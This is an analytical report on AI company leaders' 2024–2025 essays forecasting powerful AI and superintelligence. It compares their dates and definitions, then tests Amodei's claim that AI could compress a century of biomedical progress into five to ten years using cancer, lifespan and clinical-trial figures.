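# AI Company Leaders' Essays on When Powerful AI Will Arrive, 2024–2025

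## Which essays are these, and what dates do they give?

Between September 2024 and December 2025, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies published essays under their own names about the future of AI. Each essay describes what AI will soon be able to do, roughly when, and what good will come of it, including cures for most diseases, cheap energy, faster science and a richer world. Most of these companies are frontier labs, which means they train the most capable AI models of their time. Their heads therefore see new systems before the public does, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

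Sam Altman and Dario Amodei wrote most of the essays. Altman runs OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT introduced the technology to a mass public in November 2022. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, and has a professional background in biology and neuroscience. Altman had already published a forecast in March 2021, "Moore's Law for Everything". In it he predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, work on assembly lines within ten, and do almost everything, including scientific discovery, over the following decades. In an essay three and a half years later, he gave his forecast in days rather than years.

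In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, might be "a few thousand days" away. The next month, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Altman (2025) published "Reflections" and "Three Observations" on his blog that winter, and in June he set out what he expected year by year in *The Gentle Singularity*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July. Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft AI, gave its view in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November. The last of these essays is *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary piece Altman wrote for OpenAI in December.

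Besides the essays, two company documents also give dates. In March, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for policy advice. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, gives the years 2026 and 2028.

| Author | Date | Essay or document | Dated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 23 September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days" |
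| Amodei | October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | Powerful AI "as early as 2026", possibly much later; then 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years |
| Altman | 5 January 2025 | "Reflections" | First AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 |
| Altman | 9 February 2025 | "Three Observations" | By 2035, anyone should be able to draw on as much intellect as all of humanity had in 2025 |
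| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Altman | 10 June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Novel insights from AI likely in 2026; robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027 |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 30 July 2025 | "Personal Superintelligence" | Superintelligence "now in sight"; no year |
| Suleyman | 6 November 2025 | "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" | Medical superintelligence "in the next few years"; cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040 |
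| OpenAI | 6 November 2025 | "AI progress and recommendations" | "Very small discoveries" by AI in 2026; more significant ones in 2028 and beyond |
| OpenAI (Altman) | 11 December 2025 | "Ten years" | Superintelligence "almost certain" within ten more years |

### The vocabulary

The claims in the last column are hard to compare, partly because the authors do not use the same words for the same things.

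AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level, but each author defines it differently. In "Three Observations" Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Suleyman uses a much stricter definition, the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks. The choice of definition affects the dates. In January 2025 Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", though he did not explain the traditional understanding, and by June he was writing as though the world already had "something close to AGI". A reader who accepts Suleyman's definition could reject both claims. Definitions of AGI also govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and Altman says in a footnote to "Three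 Observations" that his usage does not change them.

Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI had earlier described it as "vastly smarter than humans", a phrase VentureBeat repeated in its coverage of "The Intelligence Age". Fortune (2025), reporting on Zuckerberg's plans, called it "a vague term". Neither Altman nor Zuckerberg offers a test that outsiders could use to tell whether superintelligence had arrived, so a date for it is of little use as a forecast.

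A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's performance improves predictably as its makers add computing power and data. Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this formula, multiplying the resources by a given factor always adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 units to 100 gives the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000.

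Recursive self-improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which can then speed up the research further. The essays differ on how much of this already happens and how much it matters. Altman, in June 2025, saw "a larval version" of it in the way existing AI tools help people build new ones, but acknowledged that this is far from a system rewriting its own code unaided. Zuckerberg reported "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves, slowly. Amodei expects, in a footnote, that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because things other than intelligence become the bottleneck. The practice has since grown. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research organisation, by its own count, was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many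 steps on their own) for every workday of human labour.

### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI. He finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and he takes more trouble than any of the others to say what he means. Powerful AI is a model, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, with six properties:

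1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
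3. It works on its own. Someone can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes off and does the task as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but through a computer it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
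6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially tuned for particular jobs.

His summary of the list is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

As written, the definition requires all six properties, so a model that proves theorems brilliantly but loses its way on a week-long project would not count. Some properties are easier to check than others. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is right, but there is no comparable procedure for judging whether a novel is extremely good. Amodei thought the systems of 2024 already met the speed requirement. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Running millions of copies depends on hardware, and he matches that number to the computing clusters the industry projected for about 2027. That is a year after his earliest arrival date, which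 suggests that 2026 was the early end of his range rather than the middle.

### Arrival dates and the years after them

Amodei gives both an arrival date and a period after arrival, which are easy to confuse. The arrival date is the year or period in which a capability comes to exist, and the period after arrival is a span of years that starts only once it does.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei writes that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He expects it to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That period begins when powerful AI arrives, which is when "the 5-10 year clock starts counting".

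If powerful AI arrives in 2026, five to ten years later is 2031 to 2036. Amodei gives a matching range when he pictures his list of medical advances complete "7-12 years from now", which, counted from October 2024, means late 2031 to late 2036. He remarks that this would fit "an aggressive AI timeline", so 2031 to 2036 is his early case. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 instead, the range would be 2035 to 2040. A late arrival would not disprove the claim that the advances take five to ten years, which nobody can test until powerful AI exists.

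Amodei offers no argument for the 2026 date. He says that the question of when powerful AI will arrive could fill a separate essay, and assumes for the rest of the piece that it will come "reasonably soon". He restated his timeline in a January 2026 follow-up, "The Adolescence of Technology", where, according to Fortune (2026), he writes that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years.

### Altman's dates

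Altman wrote that superintelligence was "possible" in "a few thousand days" and that "it may take longer", though he was confident of getting there. Counted from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. VentureBeat converted only one thousand days, to roughly 2.7 years, and compared that with the five years it said most experts give. This made Altman's forecast sound at least twice as close as it was. He gave no year for the benefits described in the same essay. Fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would "eventually become commonplace", he wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024).

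Fifteen months later, in "Ten years", Altman wrote that in another decade OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence". That puts the outer limit at December 2035, close to the 4,000-day mark. The two statements are roughly consistent. Together they imply that superintelligence is possible from about 2030 and nearly certain by the end of 2035.

The essays in between mostly predict smaller steps. "Reflections", which he posted on the evening of 5 January 2025, US time, predicts that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". In "Three Observations", a month later, he described a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but said only that it would come "eventually". He did give a year for a change across society, writing that by 2035 anyone "should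 be able to" command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. It is hard to tell whether that "should" is a prediction or a wish. The same sentence goes on to say that everyone should have access to unlimited genius, which reads more like a policy goal.

"The Gentle Singularity" gives the clearest sequence of dates. Altman says agents that do "real cognitive work" had already arrived in 2025. He writes that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He is appropriately less confident about later years. But he doesn't specify how many robots there would be, which tasks they would do or how novel the insights would be, so one robot folding laundry in one house would arguably fulfil the 2027 prediction.

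His account of the 2030s is even less precise. He writes that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", and that by 2035 the world may go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonisation the next. He also makes a prediction that almost any outcome would partly fit: the decade "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but it is likely to be wildly different from any earlier time in other, still very important ways.

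### Zuckerberg, Suleyman and the missing essay by Hassabis

Zuckerberg's letter is about 600 words long and is more about purpose than timing. He writes that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for determining what people will use it for. He doesn't say that superintelligence will exist by 2030. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps with their own goals, such as creating something, having an adventure or being a better friend. Glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become people's main computing devices. He contrasts this with the aims of unnamed others in the industry who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

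Suleyman published his essay on the same November day as OpenAI's statement, and in it he announced a new superintelligence team that he would lead. He had joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products. According to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company's deal with OpenAI at first set clear limits on what he could do there.

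He wants superintelligence that stays within particular domains, has limited autonomy and remains under human control, which he calls "humanist superintelligence". He would rather people stopped "endlessly debating capabilities or timing", and he gives no date for superintelligence in general, but he does date two of its uses. He says medical superintelligence will arrive "in the next few years", meaning expert-level diagnosis across the full range of conditions, together with planning and prediction in clinics. His evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that he says solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, where human doctors reach about 20% at most. He also predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI playing "a big part" in delivering it. The medical prediction starts from a measured result, although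 diagnosing written cases is a narrower task than running a clinic. For the energy prediction, he lists things AI might help with, from lighter batteries to fusion, but doesn't estimate how much sooner any of them would come.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published no comparable essay with dates in these years. Fortune's author page *Demis Hassabis* lists two commentaries that he wrote with James Manyika about AI in science, from November 2024 and February 2026. His dates for AGI come from press reports and interviews. In June 2025, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported his claim that AGI would allow people to start colonizing the galaxy in 2030. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could appear by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*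 (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, summarised his definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. This falls somewhere between Altman's "many fields" and Suleyman's "all tasks".

### The two company documents

Anthropic sent its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI Action Plan. The company included a date for powerful AI to show why its recommendations were urgent. It asked the government to test AI models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, help the labs guard against theft, use AI across federal agencies and prepare for large changes in the economy. It also wanted 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, because it projected that training a single frontier model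 would take about five gigawatts by then.

Within five months, the date for powerful AI went from the earliest possible one in Amodei's essay to the expected one in Anthropic's public announcement. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could take much longer. In its submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and left out the possibility that they could take much longer. Its website then stated that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay. The submission's only unhedged deadline is in its opening, which states that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", meaning before the presidential term ends in January 2029.

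Anthropic's March 2025 submission defines powerful AI less strictly than Amodei's October 2024 essay. It lists four properties instead of six, omitting the millions of copies, the speed of 10 to 100 times a human's, and the collaboration between copies. It also requires intellectual ability only "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners, while the essay required ability greater than theirs. Both use the phrase about a country of geniuses. Anyone who checks Anthropic's date has to say which definition they are using, because a system could meet the March 2025 definition and still fall short of the October 2024 one.

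OpenAI's statement of November 2025 is more cautious than Altman's essay of that June. Altman thought AI would likely produce "novel insights" in 2026, while OpenAI expects "very small discoveries" that year. The company is "pretty confident" that it will have systems that can make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it says it could be wrong. It reports that in a few years AI went from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and it expects tasks that take days or weeks "soon". It also says existing systems seem closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but doesn't explain how to measure this.

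OpenAI set itself firmer targets that same autumn. Fortune's report of September 2026 lists an "automated research intern" by that month and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Both goals are for the company's own laboratory, so OpenAI can work towards them directly, and it also decides whether it has met them.

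## How does Amodei get a century of medical progress into five to ten years?

Dario Amodei assumes that powerful AI exists and asks what would still slow it down. Within those limits, he estimates that biology could advance about ten times as fast as it does now. He bases his "compressed 21st century" on this rate.

Amodei starts by rejecting two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within days or even seconds, an event often called the Singularity. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the planner is. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because scarce data and slow institutions already limit progress. In a footnote he says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious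 concern, though he doesn't think they fully hold the view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world as well as do analysis.

These replies rule out only the extremes. An unavoidable delay could last a month or thirty years, and "drastically" could mean two or a hundred times as fast. To get a number in between, Amodei uses an idea from economics.

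### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. The answer depends on what else the business has. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes asking in the same way how much greater intelligence helps with a task, and how soon. The more it helps, the higher the returns to intelligence. When the returns are low, something else is in short supply, and he lists five things it might be.

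Greater intelligence doesn't make cells or animals grow faster, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A large project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. A lack of data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

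Some things are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another under gravity, small errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold gain in precision extends a forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. Laws, habits and governments also limit progress, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, physics sets limits, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

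Most of these limits loosen over time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn, or help to redesign the clinical trial system. Amodei expects the limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, although it will never get around physical laws. The list is sensible, but it contains no quantities, and someone who expected medicine to advance only twice as fast could accept all of it. Amodei gets the factor of ten from his account of how biology advances.

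### Why biology might go ten times faster

Amodei says the main limits in biology are the speed of the physical world, the quality of data and the complexity of living things. Human constraints come in later, with clinical trials. He has worked on methods for measuring the proteins in cells, and says that even very large sets of these measurements are noisy and don't show which types of cell the proteins came from, where in the cell they were, or what stage of its life the cell was in.

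For reasons like these, many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for them. They say it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei thinks they misunderstand what he is predicting. He imagines AI as "a virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. Such a system would help produce data as well as interpret it. His definition of powerful AI includes working alone for weeks and controlling equipment because a program that only answered questions would not meet the biologists' objection.

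He then makes a claim about history. A surprisingly large part of biology's progress, he writes, has come from a tiny number of discoveries, most of them tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. His examples include:

- CRISPR, a technique for editing genes
- genome sequencing
- advanced microscopes
- optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it
- mRNA vaccines, which scientists can redesign quickly for a new disease
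- CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a target such as cancer

Amodei estimates that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year and says that these discoveries together "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in the field. He gives no count of discoveries or measure of progress to support these figures.

He thinks many more talented and creative researchers could make these discoveries at ten times the present rate or more, for several reasons. The same people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a natural part of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects also tend to be scrappy, or afterthoughts with low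 expectations, so money alone doesn't seem to produce them. And many, perhaps most, of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could work on them at the same time. He concludes that scientists who were better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more.

The CRISPR case supports Amodei well, since what was missing there does seem to have been an idea. His mRNA example is weaker. He cites it as a discovery that was delayed for years because the scientific community would not support promising work, but somebody already had the idea and lacked backing, and a cleverer researcher might have met the same indifference. Repeated success also has another possible explanation, since a scientist who makes one great discovery then attracts the best students and equipment. The scrappy projects count against that explanation only if they are typical, and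 Amodei doesn't say how he chose his examples.

Amodei's company has since begun to test the idea. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which links to Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it had formed a research group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries of this kind. With only high-level direction from the group's scientists, Claude found an unknown enzyme system associated with an array of DNA repeats, a pattern similar to CRISPR. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the researchers had used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the company's experts did not know what the system does. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the finding had soon become controversial.

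The discovery of CRISPR, too, began when someone noticed an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. By Amodei's account, it then took 25 years for anyone to see a use for it. Claude has shown that AI can notice such patterns largely unaided. To support the claim of tenfold faster progress, AI would also have to shorten the time it takes to turn a pattern into a useful tool.

### From ten times the discoveries to ten times the progress

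Amodei guesses that powerful AI could "at least 10x the rate" of major discoveries. If that rate rose from one a year to ten, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as 50 to 100 years bring now. Fifty years of progress in five, or 100 in ten, would be a tenfold speedup, but his ranges also allow for 50 years in ten, which is only fivefold, and 100 years in five, which is twentyfold.

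Making discoveries ten times faster also wouldn't necessarily make overall progress ten times faster. Suppose (this calculation isn't Amodei's) that major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times faster. Fifty years' worth would take about nine years, which is within Amodei's range of five to ten, but 100 years' worth would take about 18.

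Amodei addresses the gap by saying that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from" the major discoveries. He also expects AI to do nearly all of a biologist's work, which would speed up the other half as well. This is a reasonable answer, although the work that follows a discovery can itself take a long time. He mentions that scientists have constantly improved CRISPR since developing it, making it more accurate and targeting it to particular cell types. Safe use in people, he notes, requires all of these improvements.

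Amodei thinks a hundredfold rate may be possible, but he stops at tenfold because he is "very skeptical" that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year. Too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Yet he is open to the much more extreme-sounding idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

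The two positions are consistent if some of the delay is fixed. Both 100 years of progress in one year and 1,000 years in ten mean progress at 100 times the normal rate. But suppose some experiments can't be sped up and take two years in total. A century of progress in one year is then impossible, however fast the other research goes. Making 1,000 years of progress in ten would require the remaining eight years to run at 125 times the normal rate, which is extraordinary but not ruled out by the delay. Amodei calls this delay "latency" and expects that a great deal of work could go on alongside it.

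### Clinical trials

The obvious objection to any fast timetable in medicine is that new drugs have to go through trials in people, which take years. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy makes trials slower than they need to be, but he thinks much of the delay occurs because most new drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. Researchers need a very large study to tell whether such a drug does more good than harm, and regulators then face a difficult judgement.

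The statistics support him on this point. The number of patients a trial needs is generally proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with half the effect of another needs about four times as many patients, and one with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many. A drug that plainly cured most people would need only a small trial.

His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks approval should have taken about two. He allows roughly a year from start to finish for a very effective drug, and "a few tries" to get it right. Three one-year trials in a row would leave two to seven years of his period for everything else. A year is much shorter than the current average for clinical trials, which OpenAI puts at nearly 7.5 years in a policy paper.

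Even a powerful drug can take a long time to test. To show that a treatment prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait until a comparable group without the treatment would have developed it, and a better drug does not shorten that wait much. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, which takes decades. He hopes that better animal and cell experiments, or even simulations, will predict what happens in people and so reduce the number of rounds of human testing. His timetable for the slowest diseases therefore depends on finding a reliable way to predict a treatment's long-term effects without waiting for them.

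Amodei is more confident about what happens after approval. Patients and doctors generally adopt new medicines once they exist, whereas nuclear power has met political resistance even though it works.

### How much waiting can the prediction bear?

A simple model, which is not in the essay, gives a sense of how little delay a tenfold speed-up allows. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and suppose that all the other work goes *k* times faster. Then:

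speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The table uses a *k* of 50, which is within the range of 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei gives for powerful AI.

| Share of time that nobody can shorten | Greatest possible speed-up | Speed-up if the rest goes 50 times faster | Time for 100 years of progress at that speed-up |
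|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.0 times | 51 years |
| 20% | 5 times | 4.6 times | 22 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 8.5 times | 12 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 14.5 times | 7 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 34 times | 3 years |

A tenfold speed-up is thus possible only if the fixed share is at most 10%, or about 8% if the rest of the work goes 50 times faster. If the rest goes only ten times faster, the fixed share must be zero.

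For a project that takes a year today, 8% is about 30 days. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty writes that nearly all molecular biology experiments require copying a piece of DNA and getting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Four rounds at a week each would take almost all of the 30 days. For a drug that takes ten years to develop, 10% is one year, about what Amodei allows for a single trial.

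Protein design is a current example of work that AI has sped up unevenly. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and a small protein made to do this is called a binder. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, creating one from scratch has historically taken engineers months per target. Claude can now do the design work, but making and testing the protein still takes weeks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes. If testing takes three weeks, instant design would make the whole job ten times faster if design once took 27 weeks, but only five times faster if it took 12. A working binder also needs much more work before it can become an approved drug.

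The model applies only to work that has to happen in order. Ten teams that each take a year to make an independent discovery will together make ten discoveries a year, even though each discovery still takes a year. If most major discoveries are independent, as Amodei claims, more teams can multiply the rate of discovery even if each one takes as long as before. Working in parallel helps much less with turning a discovery into a treatment, because someone has to design the drug, test it in animals and then in people, and perhaps start again after a failure. More teams can develop more treatments at once, but patients still have to wait for at least one to be finished. To get cures within five to ten years, Amodei needs both many discoveries in parallel and a short path from each discovery to the clinic. He has better evidence for the parallel discoveries than for the short path.

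### What he expects the compressed century to bring

Amodei turns the general claim into a list by asking what human biologists would achieve without AI in the next 100 years. He looks at what was achieved in the 20th century, extends the trends of the early 21st, and imagines what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would make possible. He admits that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology".

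| Area | What Amodei expects | Where he expects difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving hospital strains that resist many drugs; poverty, which may prevent worldwide eradication |
| Cancer | Possible cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases | Some rare and stubborn cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening to prevent most of it, and perhaps a safer descendant of CRISPR to cure most existing cases | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
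| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means once scientists understand the cause | Reversing damage that has already happened |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | Most seem easier to him than cancer or Alzheimer's |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions | Conditions that come from the structure of the brain |
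| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may know by then whether it has happened |

He also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom".

He treats mental illness separately but argues that neuroscience also advances through a few new tools, so AI should speed it up by a similar amount. He sees four ways to make progress: new drugs and genetics, devices that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, better theories of how the brain computes, and improved behavioural therapy, including an AI coach. Work on AI may help with the theories. Researchers found a computational mechanism in artificial neural networks that other scientists later found in the brains of mice, and the artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains.

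He guesses that together these would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI, and so within five to ten years with it. He names depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is less sure about psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, where parts of the brain may have developed differently from the start, but wonders whether AI could make an adult brain more changeable again. Embryo screening might prevent much mental illness, but because many genes contribute to mental illness, parents could unknowingly select against good traits too. He also expects help with everyday problems such as anxiety and poor concentration, and thinks ordinary experience could become much richer. He says copying a mind into software probably won't happen within the five to ten years.

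Curing mental illness is among Amodei's least supported medical predictions. He can point to a trend for cancer and lifespan, but he gives no rate at which cures for mental illness have been arriving, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. The 100-year figure he divides by ten is a guess.

### Testing the cancer prediction

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for the last few decades, so human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. If the rate keeps falling by 2% a year, it will be about 87% lower after 100 years (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), which fairly counts as "most". After 50 years, the lower end of his range, it will be 64% lower.

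The 95% cut is harder to reach. At 2% a year it takes about 148 years, roughly one and a half times the century he proposes to compress. Progress would have to be about 15 times faster to achieve it in ten years, and about 30 times faster to achieve it in five. His trend and tenfold speed-up together imply a fall of 64% to 87% over five to ten years, which is short of 95%.

The 2% figure is about right for recent years but too high for the period since 1991. Cancer death rates in the United States fell by 2.1% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths*. But they fell by 34% in total from 1991 to 2023, according to Click2Houston's *American Cancer Society to release its 2026 report* (2026), which is only about 1.3% a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by about 73% in a century, and a 95% cut would take roughly 230 years.

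The American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the fall in the cancer death rate largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Better biology can speed up detection and treatment, but it does much less to reduce smoking. The gains from a country giving up smoking also come only once, so part of the past trend will not repeat.

Amodei predicts a 95% cut in new cases as well as in deaths, but for new cases he has no falling trend to extend. Click2Houston reports that several cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, are still becoming more common. The Society expects about 2.1 million new cases and 626,000 deaths in the United States in 2026. Cuts of 95% would leave roughly 106,000 cases and 31,000 deaths. For prevention, Amodei hopes for very selective drugs that would destroy a cancer at its earliest stage. Such drugs would be a complete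 break from the past trend, which is possible, but the trend is not evidence that they will arrive.

### Testing the lifespan prediction

Life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 during the 20th century. Amodei calls this almost a doubling and says that another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". He assumes that life expectancy grows by the same factor each century, which gives about 141, and rounds up. A less favourable reading, in which it rises by the same 35 years each century, gives 110.

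A more serious difficulty is that life expectancy is an average. If half of a population dies at five and the other half at 75, its life expectancy is 40. If medicine then enables the children to live to 75 as well, life expectancy rises to 75, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Much of the 20th century's gain came this way, as vaccines, clean water and antibiotics prevented early deaths. Once few people die young, preventing early deaths can add little more, and reaching 150 would require slowing ageing.

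Amodei concedes this, writing that the methods will "obviously" differ from those of the last century, which mostly prevented childhood deaths. In a footnote he says that in this case he is willing to trust the statistical trend despite the biological differences, because human science would probably find some way to continue it. But the trend came largely from fewer children dying, so it is weak evidence about how long adults can live.

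Amodei has some direct evidence about ageing. Existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% with few ill effects, and some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a human can. Rats are more closely related to humans, but even a 50% gain is only halfway to doubling lifespan.

Nobody could confirm the prediction by observation within five to ten years, because a person who turns 75 in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2111. Amodei acknowledges in another footnote that people might double the human lifespan in that period without yet knowing it. He therefore thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological measure of ageing. Researchers would have to be able to use it to judge a treatment in months, and it would have to keep reflecting real ageing after they began designing treatments around it. He also suggests that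 people who reached 150 might live long enough to benefit from further advances, and so might live as long as they wished, but he adds that biology may not allow it.

### How firmly Amodei holds these figures

Amodei warns near the start that the essay is "unavoidably going to consist of guesses", though he hopes they are educated ones. He uses the same word for key parts of his argument, namely the five limits on intelligence, the tenfold rate of discovery and the claim that a century of neuroscience would cure most mental illness. He says his list of medical advances "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He would like a group of experts in biology, economics and other fields to write a better version, using his as a "starting prompt".

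Amodei publicly repeated the prediction several times in 2026. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported in September that Amodei expected AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November he told investors, in a video for Anthropic's stock market flotation, that four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems for medicine in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's timetable began only once powerful AI existed, and that he had set different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, such as prevention for Alzheimer's and improved treatment for heart disease. The tenfold speedup he guessed at has since become a company goal. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026) reports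 that Anthropic wants to shorten the whole research and development timeline in the life sciences by a factor of ten.

Less than ten years from November 2026 means before November 2036. If the advances take five years, the fast end of the essay's range, powerful AI could arrive as late as 2031 and still leave enough time, but if they take ten, it would have to exist already.

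## Could medicine and poor economies change that fast?

Amodei's medical timetable requires each discovery to reach the clinic quickly. Drug companies and their advisers have measured that process for decades, so there is good evidence about how much of it AI would have to remove. There is less evidence about poor economies, but Amodei gives a growth rate for them and the resulting income.

### How long a new drug takes

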